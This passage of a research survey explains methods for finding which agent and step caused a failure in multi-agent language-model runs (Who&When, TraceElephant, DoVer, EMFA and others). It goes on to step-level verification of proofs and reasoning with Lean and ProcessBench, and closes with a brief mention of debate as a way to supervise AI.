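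All three methods did much worse on long logs, finding almost no decisive steps in logs of 93 to 130 steps. One likely reason for the step-by-step method's poor results is that a single false alarm ends the search. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of sound steps, it would reach a mistake at step 50 in about 8% of logs (0.95^49).

Combining two methods helped a little. The all-at-once method named an agent, and the step-by-step method then examined only that agent's actions. This raised step accuracy on the long logs from 7.9% to 12.3%, but the model had to process almost nine times as much text as with the all-at-once method alone.

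The methods were more useful for counting failures across many logs. In the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the agent that most often made decisive errors. A developer could therefore use the methods to decide which agent to improve first, even though most of the individual steps they chose were wrong.

### Who is responsible for an unchecked fact?

Another definition leads to a different answer for the population example. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset called TraceElephant, in which the responsible step is the first one at which failure becomes inevitable, meaning that every valid way of continuing the run ends in failure.

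The verifier could still have prevented the failure after step 2, because its job was to check figures. TraceElephant would therefore blame the verifier at step 4, while Who&When can blame the researcher at step 2. If the team had no verifier and no other agent had to check the figure, the researcher would be at fault under both definitions. So adding a verifier can change which agent is blamed even if the researcher does the same thing.

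Language models can act differently on each run, so it is hard to say literally when a failure became inevitable. The orchestrator might have noticed at step 5 that the population figure had no source, in which case failure was not yet inevitable at step 4. Chen and colleagues settle such cases by the agents' roles, blaming the step where an agent responsible for catching an error fails to do so. The verifier's role serves as an informal contract, so the verdict depends on its instructions. If it had been told to check only the arithmetic, it would have done its job, and the blame would fall on the researcher instead.

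Both verdicts suggest useful repairs, since a developer could stop the researcher from inventing figures or make the verifier require a source. But a method that always names the researcher would be right in this case under one definition and wrong under the other, so accuracy scores from the two datasets are not directly comparable.

Neither definition covers the case where no single correction is enough. Suppose the calculator had also divided by the wrong area, regardless of the population figure. Correcting either mistake alone would still leave a wrong answer, so the run would have no decisive error under the first definition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This requires comparing wrong answers, which they do by measuring how close each is in meaning to the correct answer. That may work for a paragraph of text,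 but it is less clear how it should rank two wrong numbers.

### Logs that show what each agent read

An investigator can judge the verifier by its role only if the log includes the verifier's instructions. The Who&When logs record what the agents produced but leave out much of what they received. If an agent doesn't use a fact that another agent found earlier, the log may not show whether it overlooked the fact or never received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that these missing inputs make at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably.

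TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs with full logs, which include each agent's instructions, the text it received, its tools and the design of the system. The runs come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent. SWE-agent has only one agent, so its planning, coordination and tool-using modules count as the components. The researchers collected the logs using a program placed between each system and its language model to record every request and reply.

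Three experts labelled the agent and step at fault in the failures. Agreement between their first, independent labels was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

The best method that only read the logs used a language-model agent as the investigator. The investigator could look through the outputs of all the steps and then open individual steps to see their inputs. When it ran on GPT-4o and was given the correct answer to the task, it identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the faulty step in 30.3%. Without the correct answer, these figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

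The researchers then removed parts of the log to see how much each one mattered.

| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's design and configuration | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Step accuracy was therefore 13 percentage points higher with full logs than with output-only logs, a relative increase of 76%. Both kinds of log were tested with the same model and the same failures, so this comparison is better evidence for recording the inputs than a comparison between the two datasets would be. It also suggests that missing information caused some of the poor results on Who&When. But even with full logs, the method identified the wrong step about 70% of the time.

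Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. Step accuracy was 52% when the responsible step was in the last third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the first. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may cause no visible problem until a later search fails, whereas a late mistake often leaves direct evidence, such as a contradiction between two web pages.

Giving the model the whole log at once also located more faulty steps than going through it step by step, the reverse of the earlier result. This is possibly because full logs are so long that the step-by-step method overloads the model. The best way to present a log may therefore depend on what it contains.

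### What newer models can find

Newer models do much better than GPT-4o. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues report results for five recent commercial models and seven small open ones on part of Who&When. They prompted the models directly, without specialised software for analysing the logs.

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
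|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Small open models | 24–41% | 8–22% | 18–61% | 0–11% |

In 2025, the best of the three prompting methods with GPT-4o found 25.5% of the faulty steps in short logs and 8.8% in long ones. The best figures are now about twice as high for short logs and about four times as high for long ones. Some of that gain could have come from training on the logs or their labels, because the dataset has been public since 2025.

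The ranking of the commercial models is uncertain. Judging from the percentages, the researchers appear to have tested about 63 short logs and 28 long ones. If so, Terra beat Sol by only one short log, and Opus 4.8 found the right step in 11 long logs, compared with 10 for Opus 5. With 11 successes in 28 logs, Opus 4.8's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

Zheng and colleagues say that the commercial models did only modestly better than much smaller ones on the long logs, and they conclude that larger models alone will not solve the problem. Their figures give limited support to the first claim, since the weakest commercial model found 25% of the faulty steps in long logs and the best small model found 11%. Size made little difference among the small models, which have half a billion to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but this is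 weak evidence about much larger models.

### Information that small models do not report

The main question in the October study was whether the small models contain information about the faulty step that they fail to put into their answers. To find out, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal values. The method works as follows:

1. Run a log through the model and save its internal values at the end of each step.
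2. Train a classifier on logs whose faulty steps people have already labelled. It gives each step a score, s = w · x + b, where x is the rescaled list of internal values and w and b are numbers learned in training.
3. Score every step in a new log and choose the highest.

In a method they call grafting, the researchers also tried to pass such information into the model's answer. Language models contain attention heads, units that select which parts of the earlier text to use. The researchers used the labelled logs to find heads that tended to focus on the faulty step. They also identified heads that strongly influenced the step number in the model's answer. For each new log, the software picks a step by combining votes from the first group, then changes the values in the second group to favour that step's number.

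The table shows step accuracy across the seven small models. For prompting, it uses the best of three methods for each model.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

The probes beat prompting for every model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain the information needed to attribute a failure, but their answers do not reflect it.

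However, the probes learned from human labels, while the prompted models received none. A probe might learn patterns in the labels without using any judgement the model has made about the error. For example, Chen and colleagues found that the responsible steps in Magentic-One's logs are concentrated near the beginning, so a classifier could do fairly well by favouring early steps. To test for this, researchers could train another classifier on the same labels using only each step's position and the agent's name. If the probe did much better, its advantage would have to come from something else in the model's internal values.

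The choice of probe could also have inflated the results. The researchers trained a probe at each of two places in every layer of a model, which gives dozens of probes, but do not say how they chose which to report. If they chose those that did best on the test logs, some of the advantage would be luck, particularly with only 28 long logs.

Grafting does not remove these doubts. It needs no labels for a new log, but the researchers used labels to select the heads that vote. If the change to the second group is strong enough, the model's answer will repeat the vote. The improvement therefore shows that the vote is informative, but not that the model would have used the information on its own. The best commercial models, when prompted, still found more faulty steps than any of the probes.

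### Specialised methods

FAMAS, a tool built specifically for failure attribution, applies spectrum-based ranking to agents' actions instead of lines of code. According to Chen and colleagues, it replays a failed task many times and analyses the runs. It needs a correct answer to sort the runs into successes and failures, and it has to recognise the same action when the agents word it differently.

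AgenTracer instead trains a model to find the faulty step. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) explain in *ASCon* that its creators produced training examples by replaying failed runs with corrections to find the step responsible, and by planting faults at known steps. Planted faults are easy to label with certainty, but they may differ from the mistakes that agents make by themselves, just as planted bugs in ordinary software differ from real ones.

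ASCon also learns from labelled failures, but represents each log as a graph. For each action, it combines information from the earlier steps separately from the later ones, because earlier steps help to show whether the action was reasonable and later steps show its effects. It then compares the action with the agent's role and its other behaviour. On a collection of failures in coding, mathematics and general tasks, ASCon found 63.3% of the faulty steps. AgenTracer, which was also trained to find faulty steps, found 22.4%, fewer than the 32.7% found by prompting DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model.

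A third approach traces how an error spreads, much as the contract-based search worked backwards from a broken requirement. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call their version EMFA. It has no contracts to check, so a language model judges each step instead. In the population example it would proceed roughly like this:

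1. Find the step where the failure becomes visible, which is the wrong answer at step 5.
2. Trace the information behind it backwards, from 2,000 at step 3 to 40,000 at step 2.
3. Read forwards and mark where the error entered, where agents merely passed it on and whether anyone corrected it.
4. Select up to two suspects. Select up to two more from any loops in which agents repeated an action without making progress.
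5. Ask the language model which suspect's correction would have saved the run.

In the last step, the model predicts the effect of a correction without rerunning the team, so it can be wrong about what the other agents would have done. DCFA also relies on such predictions. It links two steps only if the model classifies the earlier one as both necessary and sufficient for the later one, so it probably omits both links when either of two errors alone would have caused the later step.

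Liao and colleagues compared EMFA with other methods on the full Who&When dataset, without giving any of them the correct answers. GraphTracer, also a trained method, uses a graph of how information passes between agents. CHIEF searches a cause-and-effect graph that covers both individual steps and larger parts of the task.

| Method | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all at once | 15.9% | 5.2% |
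| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| GraphTracer | 44.4% | 28.0% |
| CHIEF | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| EMFA | 50.0% | 32.8% |

EMFA's lead over CHIEF on long logs is two logs out of 58. Some of the other figures come from the original papers rather than from new tests under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce the published results for FAMAS, AgenTracer and GraphTracer, so they left all three out of their study.

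Liao and colleagues got better evidence about why EMFA works by removing parts of it. With only the search for loops, step accuracy on long logs fell to 1.7%. With only the search for spreading errors, it was 31.0% on long logs but just 33.3% on short ones. The search for spreading errors therefore accounted for most of the accuracy on long logs, while the search for loops contributed a good deal on short ones.

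EMFA also has rules for disputed cases, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a bad plan or the one that followed it. These rules may help partly because they match the conventions of the experts who labelled Who&When. If so, they could lower the score on TraceElephant, where the experts blamed a verifier for errors it should have caught.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, avoid labels altogether. They use two versions of the same model, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. Each piece of text that an agent produced gets the score

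A = β log(p_after / p_before),

where p_after and p_before are the probabilities that the two versions assign to that text, and β is a positive constant. A low score means that the training made the model less likely to act in this way, so the step is suspicious. Oh and colleagues say that the method comes close to the step accuracy of one trained specifically for attribution. But they chose the best way of combining the scores for each application, which may flatter the result. The Who&When logs also came from GPT-4o, so the scores show how training changed another model's preferences, which may not match what would have helped the original team.

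The newest general models make it harder to judge how much this software helps. With GPT-4o, EMFA found 50.0% of the faulty steps in short logs and 32.8% in long ones. The best results from direct prompting in October 2026 were 52.4% and 39.3%, on part of the same dataset. Liao and colleagues tried three recent open models in EMFA, and all found fewer faulty steps than GPT-4o, though another newer model might do better.

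## Teams of language-model agents: whether there is one faulty step

Researchers score attribution methods against labels that name one faulty step per log. The experts who labeled Who&When discussed their doubtful cases until they agreed on a step. Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the disagreements in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* because they doubted that a failed run has only one faulty step.

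The dataset contains 289 logs from the same kinds of agent teams as Who&When. The 169 long logs, averaging 33 steps, come from Magentic-One, and the 120 short logs, averaging 8 steps, come from automatically assembled teams. Three experts independently read every log and recorded, for each step, whether the agent's action was wrong, why, and what the agent should have done. This took about 346 hours in total.

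When at least one expert marked a step as wrong, all three did so only 16% of the time. Exactly two did so 28% of the time, and only one did in the remaining 56% of cases. Pairs of experts disagreed about whether a step was a failure in up to about 60% of cases. One reason is that people have different ideas of a sensible plan. An expert who expects the team to search the web first may count writing code first as a mistake, while another finds it acceptable.

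These figures show that experts disagree about which steps contain mistakes, but they are weaker evidence of disagreement about the decisive error. In and colleagues asked the experts to identify every incorrect action, including repeats of the same mistake, and did not ask them to pick out the most serious one. Two experts could therefore agree on the step that ruined the run and still disagree about a clumsy search that did no harm. We can't tell from the figures how much of the disagreement is of this kind.

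### Scoring a ranking instead of one answer

The new dataset, MP-Bench, ranks the steps in each log by how many experts marked them. A model reads the log three times and lists every mistake it finds, and its three lists produce a ranking in the same way. The score measures how well the two rankings match. It starts from the sum

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where gᵢ is the value of the step that the model ranks in place i. Dividing this by the sum for the ideal ranking gives a score between 0 and 1.

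Suppose all three experts marked step 4, two marked step 9 and one marked step 2. Each step's value is the share of experts who marked it. The ideal ranking of 4, 9, 2 gives 1 + 0.67/1.58 + 0.33/2 ≈ 1.59. A model that ranks step 9 first and step 4 second, and misses step 2, gets 0.67 + 1/1.58 ≈ 1.30, so its score is 1.30/1.59 ≈ 0.82. If step 4 were the only accepted answer, the model would have scored zero for naming step 9.

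The table shows the scores for the first five places in the ranking.

| Model | Long logs | Short logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Random ranking | 0.24 | 0.42 |

On the short logs, o3-mini scored slightly worse than random by this measure, although In and colleagues say that every model scored substantially above random. The model scored better than random under a version of the measure that gives extra weight to steps all the experts marked. Combining one answer from each of three different models worked better than combining three answers from the same model.

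### Why the earlier scores were so low

In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look bad at this task because they accepted only one answer. However, their comparison also uses models newer than GPT-4o, different labels, and scoring that gives partial credit. The chance level differs too, since random guessing finds about 4% of the labelled steps in the long Who&When logs, while a random ranking scores 0.24 on the long logs in MP-Bench. To isolate the effect of accepting only one answer, researchers would have to score the same models on the same logs under both rules, which this study does not report.

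Other evidence suggests that accepting only one step per log as correct was not the main problem. Under that rule, recent models found about half of the labelled steps in short Who&When logs, and the best found 39% in long ones. The original prompt also had a simple defect, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DoVer*. It did not number the steps in the log, and GPT-4o gave a step number higher than the number of steps in 14% of long logs and 21% of short ones. Numbering the steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 21% on long logs and from 15% to 40% on short ones, although each log still had only one accepted answer.

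### Fourteen doubtful labels

Doubtful labels did lower the scores, though. Ma and colleagues reviewed the labels of 29 long logs and judged 14 of them uncertain. They found three sources of uncertainty, and some logs had more than one:

- In 9 logs, the team abandoned one plan and tried another, and each attempt had its own possible mistakes.
- In 5 logs, two agents had failed to coordinate, and it was unclear which was responsible.
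- In 7 logs, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

One of the 14 logs shows the first two problems. The team had to find a picture that NASA published online in the first week of August 2015. It first scrolled through the archive, and the experts blamed the browsing agent for not scrolling to the bottom as instructed. The team then tried the site's calendar, and the orchestrator told the browsing agent to select 2015 with a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting that the control was missing.

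Ma and colleagues think it would be wrong to blame only one of these agents. A contract for the browsing agent could settle part of the question. If the contract included the assumption that every control the agent was told to use existed, the orchestrator's instruction violated that assumption. If the contract also required the browsing agent to report impossible instructions, the browsing agent violated its guarantee too. Without a contract, each expert has to decide what the browsing agent should have done.

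GPT-5 found the faulty step 53% of the time on the 15 logs with clear labels and 7% of the time on the 14 with uncertain labels. GPT-4o found it 44% and 24% of the time. One sentence in the appendix of *DoVer* states the opposite, apparently by mistake. The gap may exaggerate the effect of bad labels. Ma and colleagues found the uncertainty while comparing the models' answers with the labels, so the answers may have influenced which labels they doubted. The clear cases may also have been easier. In 5 of the 15, a content filter had stopped the language model at the labelled step, which is easy to see in a log.

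Researchers can avoid disagreement over which step to label as faulty by inserting an error themselves. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset whose 12,326 labels come from runs into which researchers had inserted one error. Because the researchers chose the faulty step, the dataset can't show whether naturally occurring failures have only one faulty step.

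### Editing a run and letting it continue

Ma and colleagues propose testing a suspected step by intervening instead of comparing it with a label. Their method, DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", works as follows:

1. A language model splits the log into attempts, starting a new one each time the team changes its overall plan.
2. For each attempt, the model proposes a faulty step and gives a reason.
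3. The model writes a small correction to the orchestrator's plan or to its instruction to another agent.
4. The software restores the team's state just before the suspected step, makes the correction, and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each correction.

The model that writes the correction receives the task's correct answer but is instructed not to reveal it. The Who&When logs don't contain enough information to restart a run, so the researchers reran the tasks with GPT-4o and saved the state at every step. They then applied DoVer to the runs that failed.

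They count a hypothesis as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. Otherwise, they measure progress by up to five milestones on the way to the correct answer. When at least two reruns carried out the correction, the hypothesis is partly confirmed if those reruns got at least about one milestone further than the original run, and refuted if they did not. If fewer than two carried out the correction, the result is inconclusive.

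| Tasks | Corrected attempts | Successful reruns | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks in Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA tasks in Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

DoVer turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes and confirmed or refuted about 30% to 60% of its hypotheses. When a different team of agents worked on GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems, 49% of the reruns succeeded.

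### What a successful rerun proves

If a run succeeds after a message is corrected, the correction was enough to prevent the failure, at least on that occasion, but the corrected message may not have been the faulty one. For example, in a new failed run of the NASA task, the browsing agent kept scrolling past the right dates despite clear guidance. DoVer changed the orchestrator's instruction so that the agent would search the archive by date and keyword. The agents then found a picture of the city of Marquette and reached the correct answer, the architects of the Marquette Building in Chicago.

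DoVer diagnosed a fault in the browsing agent but corrected the orchestrator's instruction, because it can change only the orchestrator's messages. The new instruction avoided the fault without removing it. The browsing agent may be just as bad at scrolling as before, so it could still fail on a page that has no search function.

Ma and colleagues also found that several different corrections could each make the same failed run succeed, though they don't report how often. Different corrections could also each rescue the self-driving car with two errors of 0.8 metres. But the number of successful corrections does not show how many faults there were, because a team can work around a single fault in several ways.

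A rerun can also test the wrong situation if the mistake changed something outside the conversation. Suppose an agent deletes a file and later gives a wrong answer because the file is missing. If an investigator corrects the message that ordered the deletion but reruns the team with the file still missing, the team will probably fail again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that measuring the mistake's full effect requires restarting from before the mistake, or correcting both the conversation history and whatever the mistake changed outside it.

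### What a failed rerun proves

In DoVer, a model attributed a failed run on a train timetable question to the browsing agent's failure to find a data file. The correction was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already opened. The agent followed the instruction and the run failed again, so Ma and colleagues rejected the hypothesis.

That verdict is reasonable here, but a failed rerun doesn't always rule out the suspected step, because the model may have chosen the right step and written a poor correction. DoVer puts wrongly chosen steps and insufficient corrections in the same category, so "refuted" applies to the step and the correction together.

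Sometimes the agents can't carry out the correction. In another GAIA task, the team had to find a reference at the end of an online article. DoVer told the browsing agent to jump straight to the bottom of the page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one screen, so the result was inconclusive. After the researchers added the missing tool and improved how the agent handled PDF files, DoVer's corrections solved this task and two others. Fixing these failures required changes to both the agent's tools and the orchestrator's instructions, so a search for one faulty message would have missed part of the problem.

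### Successes that happen by chance

Language models can answer differently each time, so a run might succeed on a second try without any correction. DoVer's three reruns reduce this problem but don't remove it. If an uncorrected rerun would succeed 20% of the time, a useless correction would still succeed at least twice in three tries in

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

of cases. Ma and colleagues do not report any uncorrected reruns, so we don't know how many of their confirmed hypotheses were luck. They compared DoVer with two methods that criticise the finished run and revise the answer, and neither rescued any of 26 failed GAIA runs. But those methods don't restart the run from the middle, so they can't show what a plain rerun would have achieved.

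The 49% result on mathematics is especially hard to interpret. The team solved 91% of the 2,400 problems on its first try, which suggests it could solve many of the others on a second try. The result also covers only 141 of the 214 failed problems, because DoVer did not produce a correction for the rest.

The method in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) is based on rerunning a step without changing anything. The software asks the same model to repeat the step, lets the run continue, and does this many times. If the run usually succeeds when the model repeats the step, the outcome depended on what happened from that step onwards. The software reports a margin of error for each result. C3, described in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), similarly fixes the conversation up to a decision and compares the results of several messages that one agent could have sent.

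Restarting at an early step also repeats all the later ones. Suppose step 1 is irrelevant and the agent makes the right choice at step 3 in 40% of repeats. Restarting at step 1 will then rescue about 40% of runs, the same share as restarting at step 3. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which restarting still makes a difference beyond chance.

Shah's rule can select a different agent from Who&When, which chooses the earliest decisive error. In the population example, Who&When selects the researcher agent that invented the figure. Shah's rule selects the verifier if it would sometimes reject the figure on a second try and the orchestrator would never catch the error later.

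Some runs fail only if two steps both go wrong. Shah uses Shapley values to divide the blame between them. In a three-step test model that failed only if the first two steps both went wrong, the software assigned those steps blame scores of 0.44 and 0.45, against a correct total of 0.91, and assigned the third almost none. These tests used small artificial models with known causes, so they show that the calculation works but don't show that it can find faults in real teams of agents.

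### Whether the rerun matches the original

All these methods assume that the software can restore the run as it was. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported measurement of how closely restored runs match the original for any of the methods they examined, including DoVer and *Causal Agent Replay*.

The researchers tested their own software for saving and restoring runs on 24 saved states. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a language model, and the tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies matched one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 cases at a 20% rate. The saved state had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, so each copy continued from the same wrong place. When the researchers saved and restored that position too, the copies matched the original run in all 24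 cases.

So three reruns that match one another don't prove that the software has restored the original situation. None of the differences changed the final result in this test, but nobody has measured how they would affect agents run by language models.

### Diagnosing and then repairing

Some methods introduced in 2026 use the diagnosis to produce a repair. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for single agents. A language model proposes three small corrections for each step in a failed run. A step counts as responsible if any of its corrections leads to success, and the software keeps the successful correction that changes the least text.

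CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). In most of the repaired runs, it identified only one or two steps as responsible, which suggests that shorter runs by a single agent may often have few steps where a small correction is enough. But on three of the four sets of tasks, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs, the software predicted whether a correction would work instead of running it. It also counts a step as responsible if any of three corrections appears to work. If each correction to a step that didn't cause the failure has a 10% chance of appearing to work, through luck or a wrong prediction, about 27% of such steps will be counted as responsible (1 − 0.9³).

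On the programming tasks, where the researchers did run the corrected code, CausalFlow repaired 41% of failures. Self-Refine, a simpler method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, repaired 80% without identifying a faulty step, though it changed more of the text. On school mathematics, CausalFlow required the agent to write its work in a structured form, which lowered the agent's accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only brought it back to 88.1%.

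A repair to one run also leaves the system unchanged, so the same failure can happen again. FlowFixer, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, changes the system itself. It works on workflows that developers build by connecting ready-made components, such as a language model, a search tool and a piece of code. Nobody has written contracts for these components, so a language model infers them from the task and the component's role:

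1. The model writes checks for each component, such as "the itinerary must stay within the budget".
2. The software compares the log with the checks. It suspects a component more if it failed many checks or comes early in the workflow.
3. The model chooses a probable cause from a list of 16 and proposes a change to the workflow.
4. The software rejects changes that are clearly unsuitable, then runs the new workflow on the input that failed. If it fails again, the process repeats.

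In one example, a workflow planned a summer trip to Iceland but suggested unsuitable activities and left out hotels. The component that divided the task into smaller ones had failed to pass on the season or ask for hotels, so FlowFixer rewrote that component's prompt.

The researchers tested FlowFixer on 443 failures. It repaired 71.3% of them and identified the faulty component in 84.4%, while DoVer identified it in 79.6%. Without records of earlier repairs and of failed attempts at the current one, FlowFixer repaired only 41.7%, fewer than any of the six other repair methods tested. The researchers counted a repair as successful if it worked on the original input, so the results don't show whether the repaired workflow could plan a different trip.

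In another case, a question-answering workflow crashed when users entered very long or badly formatted questions. FlowFixer repaired the workflow by adding a component that checks the input before passing it on. The fault was a missing check, so no step in the log performed it.

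## A long argument checked step by step

Experts often disagree about which step in an agent team's log was wrong, partly because nobody has specified what each step should do. A step in an argument has a clearer task, because it is a component that takes earlier statements as inputs and produces a new one, and its contract is that the new statement is true if the earlier ones are. If the conclusion is false, either a starting assumption was false or at least one step broke this contract.

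### Proofs that a program can check

In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a language precise enough for a program to check it against fixed rules. Lean is a widely used language and checker of this kind. If a step doesn't follow from the lines before it, Lean reports an error there. The statement in that step may still be true, because the author may only have left out part of its justification. If Lean accepts the whole proof, every step follows from earlier ones, so a proof with a million steps is as trustworthy as one with ten, unless Lean itself has a bug.

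Lean cannot check whether the theorem means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. On the number line, compact sets are bounded sets that include their boundaries. The paper gives three plausible ways to write the theorem in Lean.

| Version | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | If the set is not empty, some point x has a value at least as high as every point y | True, and Lean accepts a valid proof |
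| Missing condition | The same, but the set may be empty | False, because an empty set has no points, so no valid proof exists |
| Swapped order | For every point y, some point x has a value at least as high | Trivially true, because x can be y itself |

The missing condition might lead an author to spend a long time looking for a bad step when the fault is in the theorem. The swapped order is more dangerous because Lean accepts the proof, and others may then cite a trivial fact as if it were the real theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) classifies such defects in the problem sets that researchers use to test theorem-proving software. One category covers problems that were already ambiguous or false in ordinary language.

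Lean accepts any valid proof of a statement, so a formal proof doesn't confirm the ordinary-language argument it came from. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) illustrates this with Euclid's proof that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. One valid formal proof uses symmetry and none of Euclid's steps, so it wouldn't have exposed a mistake in them.

To find a bad step in a written argument, software has to translate each step separately into a formal statement. *FaithSieve* (2026) does this, but treats Lean's result as strong evidence only if the formal statement is about the same step and has the same meaning. A translation can drop an assumption or reverse an implication, and Lean may then accept a step that the author never wrote.

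### Finding the earliest wrong step

Language models mostly reason in ordinary language, where no program can determine whether a step is valid. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well other models can judge such steps. The benchmark contains 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, the model under test has to identify the earliest wrong step or indicate that there is none.

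In one problem, the task is to find the number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°). The next step correctly replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°. The result is 28, but the correct answer is 152.

The step that produced cos 28° met its contract, because its result would have been correct if the previous result had been correct. People could reasonably disagree about whether to count this step as wrong, so the benchmark's task is to find only the earliest error.

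Experts still found it hard to agree on the labels. Three experts with doctoral-level training examined each solution, with a correct solution for reference. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more experts until three agreed. The researchers discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total. The benchmark therefore probably leaves out many of the errors that are hardest to locate.

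A model's score, which the researchers express out of 100, is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the share of faulty solutions in which it names the right step and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A model that accepts everything scores zero. The table shows some of the 2024 results.

| Model | School problems | Hardest competition problems | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
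| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Step grader trained on human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on estimated labels | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

The last two are process reward models, which are trained to grade each step of a solution. Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd estimated a label for each step by having a model continue from that step many times and counting how often it reached the correct answer. Some methods for agents similarly rerun a failed task from a chosen step.

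Estimated labels are unreliable because a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those to school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest problems contained a wrong step. An engineer who looked only at final answers would miss these faults, and a grader trained on final answers may learn to approve them. Math-Shepherd's low score fits this explanation, though Math-Shepherd also started from a different base model than the grader trained on human labels.

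More recent results also favour detailed labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new training method beat ordinary training on step labels by 9.2% under the same conditions. But a model from the Qwen series trained on many more step labels did best overall, and one trained on automatically generated labels scored very low.

Because o1-mini had already scored 88, researchers needed harder tests. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses 200 solutions by leading models to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, with every step labelled by people. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large process reward model, scored no more than 42 out of 100 on either measure of finding the first error. It scored higher, about 65 and 67, on judging whether a whole solution was sound, which a grader can get right even when it identifies the wrong step as the error.

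Researchers have tried to improve the graders in several ways. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) adjusts a model's internal values to control how readily it reports errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has a model rewrite a proof as separate modules and check them one at a time, so it has less text to examine at once.

### Knowing that a step is wrong but not which one

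Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error. The probability that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A judge who examines any single step will find it 99% likely to be correct, but the argument as a whole is more likely than not to contain an error. Even with separate evidence that the conclusion is false, the judge may have no idea which step to reject.

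This became a practical problem in research on supervising AI systems through debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue about a question before a human judge. For a long argument, one debater splits its claim into parts, and the opponent picks one to challenge. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to decide. If each split halves the argument, 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million steps to one.

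This is a binary search for the fault, and it works only if the opponent can tell which half contains it. The original theory met this condition by assuming that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

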